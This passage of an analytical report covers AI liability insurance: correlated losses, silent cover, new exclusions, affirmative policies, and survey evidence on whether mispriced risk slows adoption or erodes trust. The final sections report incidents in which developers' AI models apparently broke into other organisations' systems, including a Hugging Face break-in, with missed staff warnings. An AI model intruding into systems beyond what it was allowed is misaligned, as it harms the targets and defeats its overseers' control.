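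The worry is reasonable but probably too broad. An underwriter who insures one of the vetted partners can ask for tests of the partner's own system, which would be more relevant to the premium than general tests of the model. However, Anthropic's contract might forbid the partner to share the results.

Restricted access may be a bigger problem for insurers whose clients don't use the model at all. Mythos can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. If somebody misused it to attack a hospital, the hospital's cyber insurer would have to pay but would have no client through whom it could test the model. Trout and colleagues similarly write that a single release can change the risks insurers face just because agents gain new abilities.

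Insurance Business reports that the usual benchmarks are not designed to capture correlated failures. Even with full access to a model, an insurer could test it thoroughly and still not know how many of its own clients rely on that model.

### When one failure reaches every client

Correlated losses can make a premium much higher even if the expected loss stays the same. Take again the insurer with 1,000 policies of $1 million, each with a 1% yearly chance of a full loss. Suppose it must be able to pay the claims of the worst year in 200, and investors want a return of 10% a year on the capital they provide for this. If we ignore expenses and treat this as the insurer's only business, the premiums look like this:

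| How the clients depend on AI models | Average yearly claims | Claims in a 1-in-200 year | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | $10 million | $19 million | $10,900 |
| A third of the clients depend on each of three models | $10 million | $333 million | $42,300 |
| All clients depend on one model | $10 million | $1 billion | $109,000 |

In the last row, the insurer needs $990 million of capital on top of the $10 million it expects to pay. A 10% return on that capital is $99,000 per policy. A real insurer would charge less, because the same capital can also back its fire and storm policies, which are unlikely to produce large claims in the same year. But a retailer with an expected loss of $10,000 would still pay much more than that for its policy.

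None of this is an information asymmetry, but disclosure could help the insurer spread its clients across several models, which would move it from the last row towards the middle one. It couldn't move much further, because three developers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses rent, according to Trout and colleagues.

Correlated losses can also come from other parts of the supply chain. Three companies provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on, and researchers found a flaw that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. Even without a technical fault, a court ruling that expanded liability for AI would raise the expected losses of thousands of deployers on the same day.

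However, Trout and colleagues know of no such technical failure that has yet caused a major insured loss. They consider the danger low or manageable for now but expect it to grow quickly. Many firms that build AI products keep a second developer's model ready as a backup, which helps when the main model goes offline but not when it gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

Some insurers deal with the problem by excluding large failures of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend this, and would count a model's false answers among those failures. The exclusion protects the insurer but could remove much of the cover the retailer wanted. If the agent invents a 90-day returns policy, the cause may be the model or the retailer's instructions, and without good logs it is often impossible to tell which.

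One firm's agent can also repeat the same mistake many times, and the insurer's payout may then depend on whether the repeats count as one event or many. Suppose the retailer's policy has a $1,000 deductible and a $100,000 limit per event. The agent gives 500 customers the same wrong answer, and each has a claim worth $900. If these are 500 events, every claim is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they are one event, the loss is $450,000 and the insurer pays $100,000. Insurers fought over the same question after the attacks on the Twin Towers, when billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks were one event or two.

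### Silent cover: is it too cheap?

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares silent cover for AI with the situation twenty years ago, when ordinary property and liability policies covered hacking and data breaches that insurers had never priced. Commercial general liability insurance is the standard policy that covers businesses against claims for injuries and property damage. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker quoted by CSIS, found in February 2026 that the insurers who sell it "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

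A premium that doesn't account for AI risk may be too high or too low. It is too high if the retailer's agent makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced, and too low only if the agent causes more or larger losses than they did. The Lloyd's survey didn't ask about the protective effects of AI, so it can't show which is more common. It is clearer that the old premium is too low for correlated losses, because AI agents at a thousand retailers could all start giving the same wrong answer on the same morning, which human employees are very unlikely to do.

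Many businesses seem to rely on silent cover. In Jia and colleagues' survey, more than 60% of firms with over 50 employees believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI. Some of them are probably right, but when a policy doesn't mention AI, a court has to settle the question after the loss. Silent cover also makes it hard for insurers to learn from AI failures, because they may record them as ordinary cyber or liability claims.

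### What the new exclusions remove

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what each removes from general liability insurance:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
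- CG 40 48 removes only cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a firm's products and completed work.

These forms would make little difference in the case of the retailer's invented returns policy. A customer who can't return a sofa has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, so general liability insurance would not normally pay anyway. The retailer would have to try to claim under its professional liability or cyber policy. The exclusions would matter if a customer followed the agent's instructions for mounting a bookcase and the bookcase fell on somebody.

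Some insurers have written broader exclusions. According to CSIS, W. R. Berkley proposed one for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insured firm could lose its cover because of an allegation alone. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report that Berkley has applied what it calls absolute AI exclusions to insurance for directors' decisions, professional errors and the management of pension and benefit plans.

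Even the narrower ISO wording could cause disputes, because it excludes losses "arising out of" generative AI. If a retailer's employee edits an advertisement that a chatbot drafted, and the result defames a competitor, the retailer and its insurer could easily disagree about whether the harm arose out of AI.

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests by April. An American insurer generally files a form with each state before using it there. Approval only allows the insurer to add the exclusion to a policy, so the approval rate doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for example, filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Jergler, thinks insurers will probably go on to use the exclusions, but how widely they do so may not be clear until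 they renew policies.

CSIS also relies on a table from Jia and colleagues that shows which of eight kinds of corporate insurance cover each of 14 kinds of AI harm. Only 13 of the 112 combinations offer cover, and nine offer limited cover. CSIS calls this a picture of insurers' retreat, but Jia and colleagues adapted the table from a 2023 analysis by the broker Aon, published well before the ISO forms existed. A business needs only one of its policies to cover a given harm, and many of the gaps in the table have nothing to do with AI. Insurance against employment claims, for instance, doesn't normally pay for patent infringement, whether or not AI caused it.

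An excluded risk has no insurance price until someone offers separate cover for it. Trout and colleagues report that the head of AI insurance at Munich Re expects the exclusions to create demand from firms that want the cover back, though Munich Re would gain from that demand.

### Insurance that names AI

A business that wants certainty can buy affirmative cover. The Royal Gazette reports that Gallagher Re lists separate policies from Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo, while AXA XL, Hiscox and Beazley are changing or adding to existing ones. These examples give an idea of the range:

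| Seller | What the insurance covers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Financial losses when an AI model fails; cover is open to both developers and users, and some of it pays without a legal claim |
| Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's | Legal costs and damages when a model underperforms, including false answers, and regulatory violations |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents, with a safety standard that requires quarterly tests |
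| AXA XL | An addition to cyber insurance for corrupted training data, infringed usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act |
| PICC, in China | Claims that content from a firm's AI service infringed copyright, portrait rights or reputation |

Jia and colleagues note that AXA XL's added AI coverage applies mainly to companies that develop and deploy their own models, and may not cover those that use a service such as ChatGPT. A retailer that pays to use another company's model could therefore buy a policy with AI in its name and find that the policy doesn't cover its AI agent.

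The limits are at most $25 million to $50 million per client, according to CSIS. That is more than enough for a retailer worried about a $1 million claim, but Trout and colleagues estimate that it is only a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest companies need. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, which hopes to sell such cover, but even without their estimate, the limits are low for a company that could face claims from millions of customers.

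Trout and colleagues also call these policies expensive. Insurers rarely publish their premiums, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price reflects expected losses and how much is loading. The policies may seem expensive partly because buyers expect to pay little. Most firms in Jia and colleagues' survey would accept a 10% increase in premiums, but fewer than 40% of the smallest firms would. For a retailer that spends $30,000 a year on insurance, a 10% increase is $3,000, a sixth of the $18,000 premium in the example above.

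Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told S&P Global that AI will eventually affect every kind of insurance. If so, these separate products may be temporary. Jia and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether insurers will mostly sell AI cover separately or build it into ordinary policies. In June 2026, the insurer CFC built explicit AI cover into seven of its products, according to CSIS.

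### Who insures the developers?

OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, which is six times the highest limit for deployers but only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. CSIS takes the $300 million figure from an October 2025 Financial Times article that relied on unnamed people familiar with the policy, and the amount may have changed since.

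This limit is poor evidence that insurers suspect OpenAI of hiding something. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged the cover, said the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity (capital it will commit to the risk) for model providers. Only a handful of these companies exist, so an insurer can't spread their losses over a large group. One of them could also cause claims under its own policy and thousands of its customers' policies at once.

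OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives. A captive is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, so the firm pays for its own losses unless the captive buys reinsurance. This largely removes the information asymmetry, because the company that knows most about the risk also bears it. A captive doesn't help the retailer, whose insurer still can't see the developer's test results. A loss large enough to ruin the developer would probably ruin its captive too.

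### Is the worry exaggerated?

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American law professors, argue that the worry about insuring AI is exaggerated. The evidence supports them fairly well for ordinary deployers. Most of the harms are familiar, such as bad advice, defamation and data breaches, and insurers know roughly what those cost. The Lloyd's underwriters were only modestly concerned. The standard exclusions are optional, and specialists already sell limits large enough for most small and medium-sized firms.

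Missing loss data is also less of an obstacle than it may seem. Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s insurers assessed the risk of nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy, even though there had been very few to learn from. They did this by employing engineers and inspecting the plants.

But the nuclear example also shows where the objection is weaker. According to CSIS, private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay until the US government agreed in 1957 to cover the largest losses. Insurers did not have enough capital to pay for an accident, however well they could estimate its probability. They seem to face the same problem with AI developers and with failures that hit many deployers at once, where familiarity with each individual harm doesn't help much.

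The underwriters' lack of concern is weak support too, since they admitted they had little data. Renewals over the next year or so should provide better evidence. If few insurers attach the exclusions, or if those that do will sell the cover back for a modest extra premium, Abraham and Sharkey will have been largely right about ordinary businesses. If firms with careful staff and good test results can't buy the cover back at any reasonable price, the worry will look justified for them as well.

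## Does mispriced risk slow the adoption of AI?

There is little evidence so far that mispriced risk has slowed the adoption of AI. Some firms hold back projects because they fear errors or legal trouble, but nobody has shown that they would move faster if buyers and insurers were better informed. The claim that mispriced risk slows adoption is also largely a forecast, because insurers are only now adding the exclusions that would leave firms without cover.

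The argument has four steps, and the evidence gets weaker along the way:

- Outsiders lack information about AI products. The evidence for this is strong, and much of it comes from developers' own accounts of their incidents.
- Insurers and contracts therefore misprice AI risk or leave it uncovered. The evidence is moderate. Silent cover usually ignores AI, but shared uncertainty and correlated losses may explain much of the high price of separate cover.
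- Firms notice. The evidence is mixed, because most users of AI want cover for it but most of the larger ones think they already have it.
- Firms therefore use less AI. The evidence is weak, and no published study seems to have measured the effect.

### The case that insurance holds firms back

CSIS makes the argument most forcefully in a September 2026 paper, which holds that most businesses treat an activity they can't insure much as if it were illegal. Its main example is from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Ports turn away uninsured tankers, so Iran's oil exports fell sharply.

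The comparison with AI is loose. The European Union also banned imports of Iranian oil that year, so insurance was not the only cause. And ports require proof of insurance, while a furniture retailer can deploy an AI customer-service agent without providing any.

The argument applies better to companies that sell AI products to other businesses. CSIS points out that corporate customers routinely refuse suppliers who can't prove they are insured. If a start-up's liability policy excludes AI, a bank might refuse to buy its agent, even if the agent is reliable. This could be a real obstacle for small vendors, but CSIS doesn't give figures on how often it happens.

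CSIS also contrasts the United States with China, where four government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other technologies. Premiums for Chinese technology insurance reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the insurance industry as a whole. But that growth came before the guidelines, and premiums don't measure how much businesses used AI.

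AIUC has put a price on the problem. In the paper by Trout and colleagues, it estimates that some $200 billion of American output depends on insurers doing their part. The calculation starts from an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise US output by 5.4% over ten years, or about $1.97 trillion. The fund's model scales this gain by an index of how well prepared a country is for AI, on which the United States scores 0.77. AIUC supposes that the score would be 0.71 if institutions were less ready and 0.79 if they were more ready. The difference in output is then

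$1.97 trillion × (0.79 − 0.71) / 0.77 ≈ $205 billion.

The two alternative scores are assumptions, and nobody has measured how much insurance would change the index. If good insurance raised the score by 0.02 instead of 0.08, the gain would be about $51 billion. Even under AIUC's assumptions, insurance accounts for about a tenth of what AI is expected to add.

Both papers have backers with a stake in their conclusions. Fathom, a nonprofit, funded the CSIS research, as CSIS discloses, and CSIS recommends an idea Fathom developed, which is to license independent organisations to verify AI systems. AIUC, which backed the other paper, sells AI insurance. The papers aren't independent of each other either, since a Fathom employee is among Trout's co-authors and CSIS draws on the AIUC paper. The argument could still be right, but neither paper compares AI use at insured and uninsured firms.

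### Where the 60% figure comes from

Trout and colleagues also cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted deliberately slowing AI projects because they feared errors and malfunctions. They call it "no coincidence" that over 90% of business leaders want AI insurance.

The 60% comes from *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (Apotheker, 2026), a World Economic Forum article about a survey by the consultancy BCG, where Apotheker is a partner. BCG questioned 2,360 executives, mostly at companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the 60% apparently refers to the 640 chief executives among them. The 90% comes from Jia and colleagues' survey of people involved in buying insurance, so the two figures describe different people. Apotheker doesn't say whether the chief executives who slowed down wanted insurance.

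Fear of errors is also poor evidence that risk is mispriced. If an AI agent invents a returns policy in one conversation out of 100, a retailer that knew this would delay deploying it too. Mispricing causes the delay only if the retailer would have gone ahead after learning the true error rate, or after getting an insurance quote based on it.

The size of the delays is also unknown. An executive who postponed one project by a month could truthfully give the same answer as one who cancelled ten. BCG's slides on the survey, *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), give the wording of many questions but not of this one.

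The rest of the survey suggests that these companies remain committed to AI. They expected to roughly double the share of revenue they spend on it, from about 0.8% in 2025 to 1.7% in 2026. Only 6% planned to pull back if the investment didn't pay off within a year.

BCG also asked executives for their top three worries about AI. Data privacy and cybersecurity came first, at 53%, followed by a lack of control over AI's decisions or understanding of them, at 41%. Another 38% chose technological failure, up six points from the year before. The lack of understanding could reflect facts that developers don't share, but developers often can't explain a model's decisions either.

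### What 600 insurance customers can tell us

Jia and colleagues' February 2025 survey of 600 respondents is the best evidence that firms want cover. Over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums, but Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise caution in interpreting it.

The survey can't show that a lack of insurance keeps firms from adopting AI, because it included only firms that already used generative AI.

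The obstacle that users in the survey reported most often was a shortage of skilled people (36.5%), followed by problems with data (34.2%). In Germany and France, the main obstacle was resistance from colleagues, employees or customers, which about 40% of firms reported. Respondents could also choose difficulty in selecting a vendor, which may partly reflect how little buyers can learn about competing products. The survey did not list unavailable or expensive insurance as an answer, so it could have missed that problem.

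Most medium-sized and large firms also believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI. A firm that believes this, even mistakenly, has no reason to hold back from adopting AI for lack of cover.

Demand for insurance was highest in the United States and China, where firms also found AI most useful in their daily work. It was also higher among firms that used AI more often. This suggests that firms want insurance because they rely on AI, so demand can be high even while adoption is fast.

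### Why some firms decide against AI

Official surveys of non-users are more relevant, because they include the firms that might have been put off. The EU's statistics office, Eurostat, asked businesses with at least ten employees that had considered AI why they didn't use it. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an article from Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, gives these results for 2025:

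| Reason | Share of firms that had considered AI |
|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.31% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.61% |
| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 52.72% |
| AI is not useful for the business | 17.79% |

Legal uncertainty ranks second, which gives some support to the idea that unclear risk slows adoption. But the percentages apply to a small group of firms. Euronews (2026) reports much lower figures from what appears to be the same survey, probably because it counts all firms. By that count, only 2.09% of medium-sized companies consider AI not useful. Comparing the two sets of figures suggests that very roughly a tenth of firms considered AI and decided against it, so legal uncertainty would have influenced about one firm in 20. Most firms without AI have apparently never considered it.

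"Unclear legal consequences" can also mean several things. A retailer may fear that a customer will sue over a wrong answer, which insurance could cover. It may also be unsure whether it can legally put customers' messages into a model, which insurance wouldn't resolve. In either case, much of the uncertainty is about how a court will rule, which the developer doesn't know either, so publishing more test results would help only a little.

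British firms gave similar answers in the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*. The most common reasons for not adopting AI were that they saw no need for it and lacked the skills. Firms that mentioned unclear regulation considered it a significant barrier, but less so than ethical concerns and high costs.

### Adoption has kept rising

The share of EU businesses using AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). The German share for 2026 is 37%, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*.

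The US Census Bureau changed its survey question on AI use in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). It had asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and now asks whether they use it in any business function. The share of firms using AI was about 9% in mid-2025 under the old question and 18% around the end of the year under the new one, so an unknown part of the increase comes from the wording.

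Adoption has also grown since the change, though more slowly. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026.

These figures count every firm equally, so they mostly reflect small businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment. In Germany, 73% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 33% of those with 10 to 49. We would expect this gap if a lack of cover held small firms back, because they are less able to survive an uninsured claim. But they also have fewer specialists, which would produce the same gap.

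AI adoption has risen, but it might have risen faster with better insurance. A slightly better test of whether mispriced risk slows adoption is whether firms did what they had planned. TechInformed describes a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares firms' expectations with their use of AI six months later. In the last quarter of 2025, just before the standard AI exclusions became available to American insurers, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. In the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% of firms were using it.

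If the exclusions had made many firms cancel their plans, the second figure should have been lower than the first. But this test is weak, because few firms can have renewed their policies with an exclusion by then. Firms also miss their forecasts for other reasons. In 2023, long before the exclusions existed, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

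CSIS agrees that exclusions have done little so far, because people generally take current policies to cover AI. It expects the slowdown to follow the next round of renewals. It also reports that large companies accept contract terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other vendor, because the alternative is to go without the best models, so these companies seem willing to carry the risk.

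### How underpriced risk can speed adoption up

Until an insurer adds an AI exclusion, silent cover may even encourage firms to use AI. If the retailer's old policy covers its AI agent's mistakes at no extra charge, the insurer is subsidising the retailer's use of the agent, unless the agent makes fewer costly mistakes than the staff it replaced.

In this invented example, three retailers each use an agent with an expected loss of $12,000 a year, as in the earlier examples. The retailers gain different amounts from their agents each year, after paying for the model and human checks. Separate AI cover costs $18,000, which includes a 50% loading. With better information, the insurer might need a loading of only 20%, which would reduce the premium to $14,400.

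| Yearly gain before insurance | With silent cover at no extra charge | With separate cover at $18,000 | With separate cover at $14,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $8,000 | −$10,000 | −$6,400 |
| $15,000 | $15,000 | −$3,000 | $600 |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $22,000 | $25,600 |

With silent cover, all three retailers use an agent. If their insurers exclude AI and sell separate cover for $18,000, only the retailer that gains $40,000 would buy the cover and keep its agent. Adoption falls by two-thirds, but not all of that fall is harmful. The agent that brings in $8,000 causes $12,000 of expected losses, so it was worth running only while someone else paid for those losses.

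The argument about information asymmetry applies best to the retailer that gains $15,000. Its agent is worth more than the losses it causes, but the loading makes cover too expensive. The retailer might run the agent uninsured, but a single $1 million claim could ruin it. Better information would let it insure the agent and use it, provided that the loading is high because of withheld knowledge and not because of correlated losses. The effect on overall adoption therefore depends on how many firms are in this position, which nobody knows.

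### Evidence from terrorism and farm insurance

Other markets provide better evidence on what happens when insurers withdraw or introduce cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, most insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Trout and colleagues write that this halted major construction projects. The evidence usually cited is a 2002 survey by the Real Estate Roundtable, an American industry group, which found that $15.5 billion of property projects had stalled or been cancelled for lack of terrorism cover. The group was lobbying for a government backstop at the time. The economy was also weak, so some of those projects might have stalled anyway.

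Investors' reactions, however, suggest that a lack of terrorism cover was not holding back construction. Brown, Cummins and colleagues (2004), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, studied share prices around 13 events that led to the US government's terrorism reinsurance backstop in November 2002. If missing cover had been holding back construction, news of the backstop should have raised the share prices of builders, banks and property companies, but the effect was mostly negative. Brown and colleagues suggest investors may have expected the backstop to get in the way of better private solutions, so the result doesn't prove that cover was unimportant.

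Randomized trials among farmers are more reliable, because chance decides who gets insurance. In *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2014) gave some farmers in northern Ghana free rainfall insurance, some a cash grant, some both and some neither. Insured farmers spent about 13% more on their crops. Cash alone had a much smaller effect, so fear of a bad season seems to have held these farmers back more than a lack of money did.

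A trial in Malawi had the opposite result. Giné and Yang (2009), in *Insurance, Credit, and Technology Adoption*, offered farmers loans to buy improved seeds. Of those offered an ordinary loan, 33% took it, compared with 17.6% of those who also had to buy rainfall insurance. One explanation is that the ordinary loan already protected farmers, since the lender could take little from them if the harvest failed, so the insurance only made the loan more expensive. Firms with silent cover for AI, or that think they have it, may similarly see little benefit in paying for a separate policy.

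These results apply only partly to AI. AI insurers need to know how careful their customers are, whereas rainfall insurers don't, because their policies pay according to a rain gauge. A poor farmer who loses a harvest may also go hungry, while a large company can easily absorb a C$812 chatbot error. The Ghanaian trial makes it plausible that affordable cover would encourage small firms to try riskier uses of AI, but it doesn't show whether more disclosure by developers would make cover affordable.

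### A study that could settle the question

The new exclusions create a good opportunity to measure the effect. Suppose an insurer adds an AI exclusion to every small-business policy that renews from January 2027. Firms that renew in January lose their AI cover at once, while those that renew in October keep it for nine more months. A firm's renewal month probably has little to do with its plans for AI, so the firms should otherwise be similar. Researchers could check this by comparing the two groups' use of AI in 2026.

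The insurer would have to add the exclusion to all its policies, because if it excluded AI only for its riskiest clients, firms with and without the exclusion would differ from the start. Researchers should also track what each firm does with AI, using its bills and settings as well as its own answers. They should ask whether the firm has noticed the exclusion, since a firm that hasn't read its policy can't react to it. If losing cover affects how firms use AI, those with the exclusion should cut back on agents that approve refunds or advise customers, but hardly at all on tools that summarise internal documents.

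If 20% of firms with cover use customer-facing agents and the exclusion reduces this to 15%, the study would need about 900 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need about 6,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 18%.

Comparing renewals would show whether losing cover slows adoption, but not whether adoption is slower because developers withhold information. To test this, researchers could run an experiment with firms that are considering an AI agent and have no cover for it. They would randomly divide the firms into three groups, offering the first subsidised AI insurance, giving the second the developer's unpublished failure rates for similar uses, and giving the third neither. If only the subsidised insurance increased adoption, the obstacle would be the cost of bearing the risk, and disclosure would help only if it made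 cover cheaper. If the failure rates had the same effect without insurance, firms would have been holding back because they lacked information the developer already had.

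## Does withheld information erode trust in AI products?

Most Americans have little trust in AI companies, but withheld information is probably not the main reason. Trust was already low before the incidents of summer 2026 became known, and the public's opinion of AI hardly changed afterwards. Some people in the AI industry and some victims of incidents objected to late or incomplete disclosure. But experiments suggest that candour can also lower trust, and some businesses may already trust AI more than they should.

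### Trust as an attitude and as behaviour

A shopper may tell a pollster that nobody can trust AI, then follow advice from a furniture retailer's AI agent on returning a sofa. The answer to the pollster expresses an attitude, while following the advice is reliance. Whether the agent deserves the shopper's trust is a separate question that depends on how often it is wrong. Researchers don't always distinguish between attitude, reliance and trustworthiness. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) treats trust as deciding when, how and why to rely on AI, and notes that studies of conversational AI define and measure trust in widely varying ways.

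People can come to use AI more without trusting it more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 American adults in March, found that only 21% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time. That share had hardly changed since April 2025, although the share using AI to research topics had risen from 37% to 51%. Some of these users presumably check the answers elsewhere. *The “trust paradox” of AI* (Dolan, 2023) describes research in which people often supported the use of an AI technology more than they trusted it, partly from a fear of missing out.

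*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February, in which 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That share was the same in 2024. Over the same period, the share using chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, though Pew changed the question in between.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. The question is about businesses that use AI at least as much as those that develop it, so the answers may reflect bad experiences with a shop's chatbot.

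### Opinion before and after the summer of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI admitted that its staff had missed warnings. If such disclosures erode trust, polls taken afterwards should show less trust than polls taken before.

Quinnipiac University's second poll titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, repeated a question from March. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the research centre AP-NORC, which asked a question similar to one Pew had asked in February.

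| What American adults think | Before the incidents became public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| AI is developing too fast | 63% (February) | 64% (October) |

Neither comparison shows a clear change. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the true change in the first row could range from a fall of seven points to a rise of three. The second row is less reliable, because 16% of Pew's respondents answered "not sure", while the AP-NORC results show hardly anyone without an opinion.

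Opinion had worsened much more before the incidents. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) cites another Pew survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in which 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup probably also did most of its interviews too early to capture a reaction to the incidents, since Semafor reported the results on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's first public statement.

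Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favourable views of AI rose slightly, from 42% in September to 46% in early October. But the balance of opinion among men over 55 shifted by 22 points in that month, so some of the movement may be noise.

These questions are about AI in general, and people could lose trust in developers without changing their minds about AI. After the incidents, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The difference from Pew's 59% in February may not reflect a loss of trust, because Pew asked about companies, and people may judge a company differently from its leader.

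The 74% figure also can't reflect close knowledge of what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. In Navigator's October poll, 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, and 83% with Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic. Many of Quinnipiac's respondents may have been thinking of Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, who are better known and whom most Americans view unfavourably.

### Other reasons for low trust

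Low trust in AI products does not show that withheld information caused it. People can't react to a fact they have never heard, so withheld information can lower their trust only if they suspect that a company is hiding something or later find out that it was.

Growing suspicion of secrecy is unlikely to explain why more people expect AI to do more harm than good. That share rose by 11 points between April 2025 and Quinnipiac's March poll, while the share who thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI was largely unchanged, at 76% in March. Fear about work fits the timing better, because the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same period.

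Politics also affects trust. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in AI companies rose from 59% to 65%, while the share among Republicans fell from 60% to 53%. Developers disclosed the same things to both groups, so disclosure can't explain the difference.

Secrecy by AI developers might lower trust everywhere, but it can't easily explain why people in some countries trust AI much more than people in others. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that trust in AI varies widely across the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. Yet people in many of these countries use models from the same few developers, which keep much the same facts from all of them.

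Researchers at Tampere University in Finland offer a different explanation. According to TUN's *Feeling Connected Boosts Trust in AI, Global Study Finds*, the best predictors of trust in AI and its makers were positive attitudes towards AI and a sense of connection when using technology, while technical performance mattered less. The result about attitudes is close to circular, since people who like AI will usually also say they trust it.

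### Experiments that change what people know

People who feel they know more about AI are more likely to trust it, but also more likely to be very concerned about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 25% of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI trusted its information at least most of the time, compared with 12% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. The shares who were very concerned about AI were 50% and 31%. The poll can't show how knowledge affects trust, because the two groups differ in other ways. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who learns what.

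In five studies published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to choose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. Accurate evidence that the algorithm was good but imperfect therefore made people rely on it less than its performance justified.

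Explanations can help when people are already disappointed. In an experiment published in 2016, René Kizilcec varied how much he told students in an online course about how their grades were set. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less unless they received an explanation, and too much detail undid that benefit. For students who got the grade they expected, the explanation made no difference. The experiment measured an attitude, but it suggests that a developer should briefly explain an incident to the people it affects.

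Certification labels seem to raise trust more reliably. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in 2023 and found that a label increased stated trust and stated willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. But participants were reacting to the label, which would presumably reassure them just as much if the audit behind it was poor, so the result doesn't show that labels lead people to trust the right products.

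Disclosure can also reduce trust. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who said nothing. The size of the effect won't carry over to developers who disclose incidents, because admitting that you used a chatbot to write a report is very different from admitting that your model broke into a company. The direction plausibly will, since an incident is worse news.

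### How people reacted to late disclosure

OpenAI drew complaints within days of its first statement on the Hugging Face break-in. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at a competitor, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

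These critics objected that OpenAI had disclosed too little. They could not yet object to the missed warnings of May and June, which OpenAI did not reveal until late August. Their demands don't show that they trusted OpenAI's products any less, because a safety researcher would want the transcript of such an incident even from a developer they trusted.

The inquiries by state attorneys general are similarly ambiguous. Alabama's subpoena and the other states' requests to preserve documents show that officials wanted more than OpenAI's own account. But investigators normally collect evidence after a serious break-in, even when the company reports it quickly.

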